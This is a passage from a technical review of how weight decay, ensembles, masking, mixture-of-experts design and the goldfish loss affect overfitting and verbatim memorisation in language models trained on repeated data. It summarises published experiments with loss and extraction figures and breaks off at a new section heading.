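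Three models with 300 million parameters each, averaged in this way, had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. The best members for a large ensemble were usually trained for twice as many epochs and with half the weight decay of the best individual models, so each one overfitted more. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfitted members pick up different features of the data. Averaging then combines the features and cancels some of the individual errors.

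An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as a single model, but distillation can transfer most of its advantage to one small model. Kim and colleagues had the eight models generate text without a prompt. They then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on nine parts generated text to one part real text.

| Model or ensemble, trained from 200 million real tokens | Validation loss |
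|---|---|
| Best single model with a decay of 0.1 | 3.75 |
| One 300M model with tuned decay | 3.57 |
| One model of unlimited size with tuned decay (predicted) | 3.43 |
| One 300M model distilled from eight | 3.36 |
| Eight 300M models averaged | 3.32 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size (predicted) | 3.17 |

The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the single model of the same size. More surprisingly, a 300-million-parameter model trained on real text mixed with the output of one teacher of the same size reached a validation loss of 3.43. The real text was essential, since other researchers have found that training on a model's own output can degrade the next model. The teachers may also reproduce passages they have memorised and so pass them on to the student, which validation loss would not reveal.

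Kim and colleagues express these gains as savings in data. They estimate that the usual recipe would need 2.29 times as much unique text to match the predicted limit for single models with tuned decay, and 5.17 times as much to match the limit for ensembles. Both figures rely on extrapolation, and the figures for the best models they actually trained are lower, at 2.09 for a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75 for an ensemble of five. The corpora were tiny by current standards, at 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, although the savings were similar across that range.

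### Masked inputs and diffusion models

Unlike weight decay and ensembles, masking alters the input, so the model seldom sees exactly the same example twice. Interest in masking grew with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in blanks instead of predicting one token after another. For each training sequence, the program picks a random masking rate between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, it starts from blanks and fills them in over several steps.

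Two research groups reported in 2025 that diffusion models reached a lower validation loss than ordinary next-token models when both were trained repeatedly on a small corpus. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that these comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. They repeated the comparison with 100 million unique tokens and models of 257 million parameters, then applied strong weight decay to both.

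| Weight decay | Next-token model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

At a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model was better by 0.28 nats. With strong weight decay, both models improved and the difference disappeared. The results were also comparable at 140 million and 664 million parameters. Most of the reported advantage therefore came from regularising the next-token models too little.

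The table doesn't show that next-token models are better. A diffusion model's measured loss is an upper bound on its true loss, so the true loss may be lower than 3.48. The tuning was also uneven, because Xu and colleagues tuned the decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for the next-token model, then reused the resulting decay for the diffusion model.

Diffusion models did avoid the sharp rise in loss that next-token models suffer under weak decay, which suggests that masking has a regularising effect of its own. To test whether it adds anything to strong decay, Xu and colleagues kept the ordinary next-token model and gave it a second loss on a masked copy of each sequence:

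total loss = L(x) + a × L(x̃).

Here L is the next-token loss, x is the original text, x̃ is x with random tokens masked, and a sets the weight of the second term. For the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", the masked copy might be "The ___ sat on ___ mat". A model that has stored the opening words as a cue for what follows loses part of that cue and has to use whatever else is informative. The method doesn't change the architecture or how the model generates text, but each training step needs two passes through the network.

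Masking lowered the loss at every model size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and with each of five random starting points. The loss fell by about 0.006 nats for the smallest model and by 0.03 for the largest, from 3.347 to 3.317. Settings tuned on web text also worked on a collection of mostly computer code, where masking lowered the loss by 0.008 to 0.020. Using a fitted formula, Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, for corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens.

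The improvement is consistent but small compared with the 0.46 nats gained by tuning the decay and other settings of the 257-million-parameter model. It is also the net of gains and losses on individual tokens, since masking lowered the loss by at least one nat on 6.61% of held-out tokens and raised it by at least as much on 5.41%. The largest model improved on six of eight benchmarks, including a gain of 10.2 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The BoolQ gain is less certain, because small models' scores on it vary a good deal from run to run.

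### Masking only the predictable tokens

Random masking can hide words that the rest of a passage depends on. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead mask only tokens that are easy for the model to predict. They measure this by entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation.

Wang and colleagues got the idea from watching a small model overfit. They continued training Qwen3-0.6B, a finished model with 0.6 billion parameters, on a small mathematics corpus for up to 180 epochs, alongside general text. Its accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at about 50 epochs and then fell sharply. On held-out text, the loss on easy tokens quickly dropped to almost zero and stayed there, while the loss on hard tokens fell at first and then rose again as the model overfit.

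Before training, the method uses the original model to compute the entropy of every token once, and marks the half with the lowest entropy as eligible for masking. At each training step, it draws a random masking rate between zero and a maximum, and replaces each eligible token with that probability, using the average of all the vocabulary's token vectors. The maximum starts near zero and rises along an S-shaped curve centred on the point where an unregularised model begins to overfit. This schedule lets the model learn at full speed early on, whereas strong masking from the start slowed its learning.

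In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used 20 million unique tokens of mathematics, which the smallest model saw about 90 times. They compared each method at its best checkpoint. Average accuracy on five problem sets was 44.52% without extra regularisation and 45.54% with their method. Ordinary dropout reached 45.00%, random masking 44.78% and weight decay 44.74%. In a separate comparison, masking easy tokens gave 45.32% and masking hard tokens gave 44.84%.

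The advantage of choosing tokens by entropy was less clear elsewhere. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method scored 51.76%, barely above weight decay at 51.58%. On programming problems, it raised the small model's score from 29.00% to 32.97%, but random masking reached 32.90%, so most of the gain came from masking itself rather than from how the tokens were chosen.

Stronger masking delayed overfitting but eventually reduced accuracy:

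| Maximum masking rate | Epoch with the lowest validation loss | Lowest validation loss | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.704 | 44.30% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.692 | 44.86% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.689 | 44.94% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.680 | 43.80% |
| 0.4 | after 125 | 0.670 | 42.68% |

The model with the lowest validation loss was the worst at mathematics, a larger mismatch than Gao and colleagues found with dropout in the attention heads.

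### Mixture-of-experts models overfit sooner

Most of this evidence comes from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token. In each layer, a router sends the token to a few of many small feedforward networks, called experts.

Jha and colleagues compared the two kinds of model at 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters (those used for each token), with up to 8.5 billion parameters in total. For each active size, they fixed the total number of training tokens and varied the repetition rate, which is that total divided by the number of unique tokens. At a repetition rate of 32, the smallest models trained on 50 million unique tokens 32 times instead of on 1.6 billion once. The next table gives results for models with 80 million active parameters,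 including a mixture-of-experts model with 244 million in total.

| Model | Repetition rate | Training loss | Validation loss on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 4.57 | 4.86 |
| Dense | 32 | 4.27 | 5.27 |
| Mixture of experts | 1 | 4.26 | 4.53 |
| Mixture of experts | 32 | 3.17 | 6.04 |

With fresh text, the mixture-of-experts model's validation loss was 0.33 lower than the dense model's. At a repetition rate of 32, it was 0.77 higher, although the mixture-of-experts model fitted its training text far better. Repeating the data about eight times did little harm to the smallest dense models, while comparable mixture-of-experts models began to get worse at four. The pattern was similar for web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles.

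Total parameter count predicted the damage from repetition better than active parameter count. A dense model with 194 million parameters suffered about as much as one would expect of a mixture-of-experts model with the same total, falling between two such models with totals of 158 and 244 million. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that mixture-of-experts models can store almost as much as dense models of the same total size. A developer who judged a mixture-of-experts model's risk of overfitting by its active parameters would underestimate it.

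The router may make the problem worse. A tenth of the way through training, it already sent about 60% of tokens to the same leading expert as at the previous check, and this share rose to more than 95% by the end. Each expert therefore received mostly the same small share of the corpus in every epoch. Jha and colleagues also switched off one expert at a time and measured how much the loss rose. In models with 128 experts, this increase more than doubled when the data was repeated 32 times, which suggests that the experts had become more specialised.

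Several kinds of masking inside the network reduced overfitting. Jha and colleagues applied dropout to the output of each attention and feedforward component, at rates up to 0.4. They also tried output masking, which randomly removes a token's entire feedforward output, and two similar methods that act on individual experts. High dropout rates did harm when the text was mostly fresh, and output masking did less harm. With strong masking, mixture-of-experts models again outperformed dense ones, even at repetition rates above 64. No method worked as well as training on the same amount of fresh text.

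Mixing in fresh text from another source also helped sometimes. Repeating academic papers raised the loss on academic text much less when the papers made up a smaller share of the training data and unrepeated web pages filled the rest. Adding web pages did not reduce the harm from repeating code. Jha and colleagues suggest that the fresh text has to resemble the repeated text to help.

### Why did weight decay fail in one study?

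Jha and colleagues also tested weight decay from 0.05 to 0.4 and found no effect beyond the variation between runs. This narrow range may explain why they did not see the large effects that Kim's and Lovelace's teams reported. Its upper end is half the smallest value that Kim's team found best for 200 million tokens.

The gap is even wider after accounting for the learning rate and the length of training. The next table divides each run's length by its forgetting time. The ratios are rough because the forgetting times are based on the peak learning rate.

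| Run | Peak learning rate | Decay | Forgetting time (steps) | Run length (steps) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, usual decay | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 6,400 | 0.6 |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned decay | 0.003 | 1.6 | 210 | 12,800 | 61 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, usual decay | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 50,000 | 24,400 | 0.5 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong decay | 0.0002 | 1.0 | 5,000 | 24,400 | 4.9 |
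| Jha and colleagues, strongest decay | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 6,250 | 4,000 | 0.6 |

The rows for Kim and colleagues describe models with 300 million parameters, those for Lovelace and colleagues describe 16 epochs over 100 million tokens, and the last row describes models with 80 million active parameters. By this measure, the strongest decay Jha and colleagues tried was no stronger than the usual setting in the other two studies. Jha and colleagues would have needed a decay of about 3 to match Lovelace and colleagues' strong setting. Even if they ran the test on their 200-million-parameter models, which trained on two and a half times as much text, the ratio would be only about 1.6.

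The narrow range is enough to explain the conflict, but strong decay might still fail in a mixture-of-experts model. Decay shrinks every expert at every step, even those that received few tokens in that batch, so a setting that suits a dense model might erase too much from rarely used experts. Settling the question would require testing decays between 1 and 10.

Weight decay also did little when finished models were trained further. Repeating the data and averaging several models helped when Kim and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters further on mathematics, but weight decay did not. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with the smallest Qwen model, dropout and entropy-guided masking prevented the later collapse in accuracy, but weight decay did not. This is probably because decay acts on all the weights, including those that hold what the model learned from its original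 corpus. Decay strong enough to make the model forget a small new dataset between epochs would also erase that older knowledge, and the new data are too narrow to restore it.

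## Does a model that does not overfit still copy?

The results so far for strong weight decay, masking and ensembles are all losses and task scores, so they do not test whether preventing overfitting also prevents copying. It might, since both look like the result of fitting the training text too closely. If it does, a developer who stops training when validation loss is lowest, or who picks the regulariser that lowers it most, need not worry about copying.

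### A planted number in a small network

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues tested for copying in a network too small to overfit its training text, a two-layer LSTM with about 600,000 parameters. It learned to predict the financial news in the Penn Treebank one character at a time. They added one sentence to the 5 megabytes of text, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", and stopped training at the lowest validation loss. Given "My social security number is 078-", the network produced the remaining digits under greedy decoding. In repeated runs, the first two to four digits were enough to recover the rest.

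To follow memorisation over time, they planted a random nine-digit number in the text and tracked its exposure, the rank-based score in bits, which here has a maximum of about 30. They trained on a tenth of the text, always in the same order, so the number appeared once per epoch at a known point. Exposure jumped at that point and then drifted, sometimes downwards, until the next epoch. It reached 3 bits after one epoch and 8 bits after three. A score of 8 bits places the number in the top 1/256 of the candidates.

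Carlini and colleagues then cut the training text to 5% of its original size so that the network would overfit. The loss on held-out text fell until epoch 10 and rose afterwards. Exposure rose during those first 10 epochs, peaked at epoch 10 and was lower at epoch 40. If copying were a symptom of overfitting, exposure should have stayed low until epoch 10 and risen after that. Exposure was estimated from a fitted curve, so the estimate can change even when the canary's rank does not. After epoch 10 the canary ranked first among the billion candidates, so stopping training there, when held-out loss was lowest, would still have produced a model that had memorised the number.

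### Weight decay, dropout and quantisation

The network did not overfit on the full dataset, so weight decay and dropout brought no benefit there, and they did not reduce memorisation either. Carlini and colleagues therefore repeated both tests on the 5% sample. Weight decay now lowered the validation loss but had no effect on the canary's exposure.

They trained ten networks at each of several dropout rates from 0 to 90%. Rates up to 20% gave similar accuracy on held-out text, and rates above 30% reduced it. Dropout did not significantly reduce memorisation. With ten networks per rate, they could have missed a small effect, but probably not one large enough to protect a secret.

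Quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision, can test whether the network copies only because it has room for the whole corpus. With 32-bit weights, the network took up 2.4 megabytes, more than the 1.7 megabytes of the compressed text. Carlini and colleagues rounded every weight to one of 256 values, which cut the network to about 0.6 megabytes, too small to hold the corpus. The loss barely changed, from 1.18 to 1.19, and they could still extract the canary.

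Other training choices did affect memorisation, but the effect could not be seen in validation loss. Carlini and colleagues inserted a canary of eight random words five times into WikiText-103, a 500-megabyte collection of Wikipedia articles, and trained many word-level models with different settings. Test perplexity and exposure were only weakly related. The model with the best perplexity had memorised the canary well enough for it to be extracted, while others with similar perplexity had memorised much less of it. To choose one of those, a developer would have had to measure copying separately.

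### Why the average loss misses a rare string

Nine random digits carry about 30 bits, so storing them can lower the total training loss by at most 30 bits, or 0.000006 bits per character over five million characters. Even if the network could hold only one bit per parameter, the digits would fill 0.005% of its capacity. The validation text doesn't contain the number, so storing it affects validation loss only if it disturbs other predictions. It disturbs very few, because the association matters only after "The random number is".

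A model can memorise a few rare strings without overfitting. Validation loss rises only when the harm from a great many memorised details outweighs what the network is still learning from common patterns. A developer who tunes a regulariser on validation loss makes it just strong enough to prevent that rise, and a few memorised strings don't affect the strength chosen.

Each appearance of a rare string also changes the weights more than ordinary text does. Under cross-entropy loss, the push on the correct character's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave that character. The push is therefore nine times as strong for an unfamiliar digit predicted with probability 0.1 as for a character predicted with probability 0.9.

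A recent experiment on transformers supports the idea that models memorise a secret during training when doing so reduces the loss. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned models to rewrite draft emails so that each ended with a four-digit code. If the draft showed the code, the model could copy it from the prompt and did not need to remember it. These models often could not recall the code once the researchers removed it from the prompt, even after many repetitions. If the draft hid the code during training, the model had to predict the digits from the sender's name and the rest of the email, and its recall could become reliable. The number of repetitions alone is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will remember.

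### Do transformers memorise before they overfit?

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained transformers with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on WikiText-103 for many epochs. They counted a training token as memorised if it was the model's top prediction given the text before it. Larger models had generally memorised a larger share of tokens just before validation perplexity first rose, so earlier overfitting does not explain why they memorise more. They also needed fewer passes over the text to memorise 90% of it, even with the same learning rate.

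This definition of memorisation is generous because it measures accuracy on the training text, which includes words that any good model would predict. Larger models are better at predicting unseen text too. Even at 90% accuracy, a fifty-token passage contains five wrong predictions on average, enough to make greedy extraction fail. A model with 355 million parameters learned nouns and numbers faster than verbs and adjectives, which is better evidence of real storage because names and figures identify a particular passage and are hard to predict from grammar.

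Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, distinguished memorising a string from predicting it well without having seen it. They counted a string as memorised once the model's loss on it fell below the lowest loss that a model trained without that string ever reached on it. They trained 18 models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on strings from invented grammars, which gave them an unlimited supply of comparable unseen strings. The models memorised different strings at different epochs, and had often memorised some of them, sometimes many, before the loss on unseen strings reached its minimum.

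Of three strings examined more closely, the rarest crossed its threshold first. A common string shares most of its patterns with others, so a model can predict it well without having seen it, which makes its threshold hard to beat. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a model cannot learn a language optimally without memorising some of its training strings. The experiments show this for repeated passes over a small dataset, not for a single pass over a large one. Crossing the threshold is also a much weaker condition than being extractable.

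Fine-tuned models can also copy training text before they overfit. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples. They prompted each model with 12 to 20 tokens from a training example and counted the example as extracted if the model produced the next 20 tokens exactly. The extraction rate rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before validation perplexity reached its best value. Without countermeasures, it ranged from 12.2% for Pythia 2.8B to 25.7% for Llama 3 70B. Because the passages were short, some matches may reflect predictable text rather than memorisation.

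Slack and Al Moubayed also tried using a measure of copying, instead of validation loss, to decide when to stop training. After each epoch, they computed the percentage of runs of four to six tokens in the model's output that matched the training example, and stopped when the average passed 20%. Passages usually scored high on this measure before the model could reproduce them exactly, so it gave some warning. Averaged over six models, extraction fell from about 18% to 8.3%, but task performance was 7.8% below the best achieved.

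In contrast, *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) trained a diffusion language model with 165 million parameters on Wikipedia text and found that it began to produce copies at about the time its validation loss suddenly rose. Stopping early would therefore have prevented them. The difference from other studies is probably due to how the paper measured copying, which was by the average distance between each of 1,024 unprompted samples and its closest training text. Wholesale copying changes that average, but a few stored passages would not, particularly if the model produces them only when prompted. Wholesale copying may well begin with overfitting even though the model memorises individual passages earlier.

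### How many repetitions does it take?

Carlini and colleagues inserted their canary once, but the LSTM was trained on it again in every epoch. Large models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) tested whether a single exposure is enough for a model to memorise a passage verbatim. The researchers resumed training Pythia models from saved checkpoints and inserted web passages written after the cutoff of the models' original data. For comparison, they also continued training from the same checkpoints without the passages.

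After seeing a passage once, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce at most about 12 consecutive tokens of it on average, or about five if the researchers had shuffled the passage's tokens. These results came from batches of 128 examples, and the model recalled unshuffled passages less well with larger batches. Pythia's original training used 1,024 examples per batch, so Huang and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a model of this size or smaller could store an arbitrary passage after seeing it once.

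They also examined passages that Pythia 6.9B seemed to have memorised despite their rarity. These made up 6% of the memorised passages in their sample, and each occurred less than once in 5 million training examples. Of these rare passages, 54% followed a template, and the prompt usually supplied the parts that varied. Another 21% had copies with different spacing, punctuation or wording, which a search for exact matches had missed. The rest were predictable sequences, such as ordered numbers, or combinations of common phrases.

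In another experiment, Huang and colleagues resumed training from checkpoints at 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps and inserted the same passages each time, with model size and the number of repetitions fixed. Later checkpoints, which predict ordinary text better, memorised longer stretches. The same was true of shuffled passages, though models usually memorised less of them. A model that already predicts most of a passage has less left to store, so training that improves generalisation can make copying easier.

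Models can memorise after very few repetitions during fine-tuning. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters showed clear traces of codes it had seen twice, and greedy decoding recovered many codes it had seen four times. But that run also included codes repeated up to 64 times. In a run where every code appeared only twice, exposure fell to chance level. The frequent codes in the first run may have taught the model how to store codes in general, much as practice made Nguyen and colleagues' models memorise faster. However, the two runs in *Unmasking the Secret Code* also differed in the total number of codes shown.

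Memorisation starts very early in pretraining. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, took passages that the finished Pythia models could reproduce and traced them back through earlier checkpoints. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on memorised passages with more than five copies diverged from the loss on comparable unmemorised passages after 256 steps. For passages with five copies or fewer, this took about 1,000 steps, which is less than 1% of training.

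By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was right for more than 80% of tokens in the memorised passages, nearly twice the share in other passages. Its scores on a grammar test first levelled off at about the same time, so the model was learning grammar and memorising passages over the same period. Part of the early gap may come from how the passages were chosen, because text that a model ends up memorising may have been easier to predict from the start.

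### Regularisers compared with repairs after training

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, tested other regularisers on TinyMem, a set of small transformers built for such experiments. Some models learned number sequences that follow an arithmetic rule, and others learned Wikipedia text. Before training, they altered tokens at random positions in a small share of the sequences. After training, they prompted the model with the unaltered opening of one of these sequences and checked whether it continued with the altered version, which it could have learned only from that example.

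They compared three regularisers. Spectral norm regularisation penalises weight matrices that greatly amplify small changes in their input. Loss truncation removes the examples with the highest loss from each batch, on the theory that these are the unusual ones a model would have to memorise. Example-tied dropout gives each training example a few weights of its own and deletes them after training, in the hope that those weights hold whatever the model learned that was specific to that example. All the models already had weight decay.

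| Method | Number sequences: altered ones reproduced | Accuracy | Wikipedia: altered ones reproduced | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further method | 34.7% | 97.0% | 13.1% | 56.9 |
| Spectral norm regularisation | 0.05% | 96.8% | 16.5% | 57.6 |
| Loss truncation | 12.0% | 95.3% | 12.9% | 57.3 |
| Example-tied dropout | 0% | 41.6% | 0% | infinite |
| Further training on clean data | 0% | 97.0% | 0% | 51.8 |
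| Deleting selected weights (BalancedSubnet) | 0.06% | 96.1% | 0% | 57.2 |

Spectral norm regularisation worked on number sequences but failed on language. Example-tied dropout prevented copying only by ruining the model. In a harder test on number sequences, the researchers replaced everything after a trigger token with one repeated token. Models reproduced more than 99% of these sequences with no further method, with loss truncation and with spectral norm regularisation. (The paper's corresponding figures for Wikipedia nearly duplicate those in the table and contradict its own discussion, so they may be an error.)

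The two methods applied after training did much better, but they had the advantage of being given the sequences to remove, whereas a regulariser has to work without that information. They may also remove less than they appear to. Huang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on Pythia models with varied prompts and found that they often left the memorised text recoverable while making the model worse.

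### Does weight decay make a transformer forget?

The most direct test of weight decay in a transformer is *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), which studies benchmark questions that leak into the training data. The researchers inserted questions from seven benchmarks between 4 and 144 times each and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on similar questions it had not seen. A model with 124 million parameters lost its advantage on the inserted questions, even those repeated 144 times, after training on about 12 billion further tokens of fresh text. When the further training instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the model kept an advantage.

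They then resumed training from the contaminated model with four strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay made the model forget much faster. Their plots of the forgetting span 62,500 training steps at the usual decay of 0.1, but only 120 at the strongest setting. Decay that strong would probably also erase much of what the model needs. At every strength, the model forgot faster than it would if decay only shrank the old updates, because training on new text also overwrites them.

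These results help to explain why weight decay had no effect in the LSTM. Decay makes a model forget text that has stopped appearing, but the LSTM's canary reappeared in every short epoch. But Bordt and colleagues did not test extraction, and they warn that models may not forget random strings and identifying details the way they forget benchmark questions.

The Pythia study gives a reason to take that warning seriously. Eichin and colleagues split each update of the weights into parts due to the passage itself, to other training text and to weight decay. Each part changes the loss on the passage by

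−(sensitivity) × (size of the part) × cos θ,

where sensitivity is how strongly the passage's loss responds to changes in the weights, and θ is the angle between that part of the update and the direction that would reduce the loss fastest. A positive cosine strengthens the memory, and a negative one erodes it.

Training on a passage strengthened it most if the model memorised it. The average cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages with many copies, about 0.25 for those with few, and 0.18 for passages the model did not memorise. Weight decay and training on other text steadily weakened the memorised passages with many copies, so the model retained them only because it kept training on them. Both had little effect on memorised passages with few copies. The weakening was smaller in larger models, and in the largest, weight decay slightly strengthened memorised passages on average.

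If this is right, stronger decay would mainly remove passages that deduplication could have dealt with, and leave the rare ones that matter most for privacy. But the evidence is indirect. Eichin and colleagues simulated the updates from saved checkpoints, left out the optimiser's momentum and did not retrain any model with a different decay. They also counted only exact copies when sorting passages by frequency, so some of their rare passages may have had near-copies in the corpus, like those Huang and colleagues found. Those near-copies would also have kept restoring the passages.

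The next table lists what each study varied and how it measured copying. It includes the study by Han and colleagues, who found that stronger weight decay narrows the gap between training and validation loss.

| Study | Network | What it varied | Measure of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Small LSTM | Weight decay, dropout, quantisation | Exposure and extraction |
| Sakarvadia and colleagues | Four-layer transformers | Three other regularisers | Exact continuation of altered text |
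| Bordt and colleagues | 124M transformer | Weight decay | Advantage on planted questions |
| Han and colleagues | 1B transformer | Weight decay | None (average loss only) |
| Eichin and colleagues | Transformers up to 6.9B | Nothing | Extraction, with the effect of decay calculated |

None of these studies varied ordinary dropout or the strength of weight decay in a transformer and then tried to extract training passages. For dropout, this is partly because developers stopped using it in pretraining, as Liu and colleagues noted of the LLaMA models. The gap matters most for training on repeated text, where strong weight decay improves validation loss most. The strong decay that Kim and colleagues recommend should make a model forget most of a passage between epochs. But forgetting slows at the end of training, so the model could still keep passages from its last epoch.

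## Can training be changed so that a model does not store passages word for word?

Dropout and weight decay did not stop Carlini and colleagues' small network from memorising a canary, a made-up sequence planted in the training data to test for memorisation. Other methods target memorisation directly. The goldfish loss leaves certain tokens out of the training loss, so the model is never trained to predict them. Memorisation sinks are neurons set aside to store what is specific to a passage, which the developer deletes after training. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can change the weights.

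### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, changed the ordinary training loss by dropping some tokens from the average. Their goldfish loss is

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th token of the text, Gᵢ is 0 for an omitted token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that remain. The model still reads the omitted tokens as context for the words after them, so it never trains on damaged text, as it does with input masking. It simply gets no correction for its predictions at those positions.

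To reproduce the passage later, the model has to predict each token omitted from the loss using general patterns of the language. A wrong prediction changes the context for every later token and usually makes the output diverge from the original. If the loss omits one token in four, a 50-token passage has about 12 gaps. A model that predicts all the other tokens perfectly and each missing one with probability 0.5 would get all 12 right about once in 4,000 tries.

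This calculation assumes that only an exact copy counts. If the model returned to the passage after each wrong guess, about 39% of its outputs would have five or fewer wrong tokens in fifty, and a near-verbatim test that allows five would count them as copies. The method therefore also depends on wrong guesses causing the text that follows to diverge from the passage.

Omitting tokens from the loss also protects long passages much better than short ones. Hans and colleagues give an example in which the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to each memorised token and 0.95 to each omitted one, with one token in three omitted. The chance of reproducing 256 tokens exactly falls from 77% to 1%, but for 16 tokens it falls only from 98% to 75%. If the loss omits one token in four, a four-token secret, such as a short code, has a 32% chance of having none of its tokens omitted.

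### Every copy must lose the same tokens

If the program chose new tokens to omit each time a passage came up, the model would soon train on nearly all of the passage. With one token in four omitted at random, only one in 64 would be omitted every time after three copies, and about one in a million after ten. Omitting every fourth position in the training sequence doesn't solve the problem, because the same news story starts at a different position on each website, depending on the headline and advertisements above it.

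Hans and colleagues therefore use the preceding words to choose which tokens to omit from the loss. The program applies a hash function, as in MinHash, to the last h tokens. The same tokens always give the same number, here between 0 and 1. If the number is below 1/k, the loss omits the next token. With h = 3 and k = 4, for example, the words "sat on the" might give 0.12, so the loss would omit the token after them in every document. If they gave 0.61, the model would always train on that token.

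If the window h is too short, the model will fail to learn common phrases. With a window of seven tokens, it might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" with "Power". Hans and colleagues suggest 13, because runs of that length rarely recur except in copied text. But a longer window is more fragile, since one changed token alters the hash at each of the next h positions.

In the paper's own comparison of the three ways of choosing which tokens to omit, random omission was only slightly worse than hashing at preventing memorisation, a smaller difference than you would expect from the argument for hashing.

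### Tests from 1 to 70 billion parameters

To make memorisation as likely as possible, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles of about 2,000 tokens each. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss, but none with the goldfish loss, which left out one token in four. In a similar test on the opening of *Harry Potter*, the goldfish model departed from the text within a few words and began to describe "horrible families the press liked to write about".

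They then trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages that each appeared 50 times. When the loss omitted one token in three or four, the models mostly reproduced these passages no more closely than a model that had never seen them. With one in four omitted, 81% of the outputs first departed from the passage exactly at an omitted token, which is good evidence that the method works for the reason given.

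Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, tested the goldfish loss on longer texts and omitted far fewer tokens. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, of which 2% came from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. Groups of 500 excerpts, each 8,192 tokens long, appeared between 1 and 128 times. The loss omitted one token in 50, chosen by hashing a window of 50 tokens.

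Rouge-L measures copying by finding the longest series of tokens that occurs in the same order in the output and the original, and dividing its length by that of the original. Other tokens may come in between. Unrelated passages score about 0.18, because they share common words. After excerpts had appeared 128 times in training, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.97 on 500-token continuations. Given 50 tokens, it reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the 500 excerpts. The goldfish models stayed below 0.4 at every size, though their scores tended to rise with model size and number of appearances.

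The largest test used Apertus, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that Swiss universities trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, used the same goldfish settings as Xu's team and again planted Gutenberg excerpts up to 128 times. Average similarity stayed at about 0.18 for both models, however often an excerpt had appeared and whether the prompt had 50 tokens or 5,000. Greedy decoding produced very repetitive outputs, which could have hidden copying by lowering the similarity score. Random sampling produced outputs about as varied as real prose, and similarity was still at the baseline.

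| Study | Model | Tokens omitted | Times seen | Ordinary loss | Goldfish loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, trained further | 1 in 4 | 100 | 84 of 100 articles memorised | none |
| Xu and colleagues | 8B | 1 in 50 | 128 | similarity 0.97 | below 0.4 |
| Hernández-Cano and colleagues | 70B | 1 in 50 | 128 | no comparison model | 0.18–0.19 |

The goldfish loss probably does not fully explain the Apertus result. When the loss omits one token in 50, the omitted tokens are 50 apart on average, so a model that had stored everything between them would often reproduce dozens of tokens in a row. But in the 70-billion-parameter model, the longest run shared with the original averaged only about six tokens for excerpts that had appeared 128 times, compared with five for excerpts the model had never seen. Something else must have kept the model from storing the text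 between the omitted tokens.

Dilution is the most likely explanation. If the 128 copies in the first 9 trillion tokens were evenly spread, they were about 6,000 training steps apart for the larger Apertus model and 16,000 for the smaller one, compared with about 1,300 in Xu's experiment. Both Apertus models then trained on trillions more tokens after the last copy. However, among the most strongly memorised excerpts, those from the first 9 trillion tokens scored higher than those introduced later, which fits this explanation poorly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues caution that the two sets of texts may differ in difficulty. Training a second Apertus with the ordinary loss would show how much the goldfish loss contributed, but it would be very expensive.

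### What it costs, and what remains in the model

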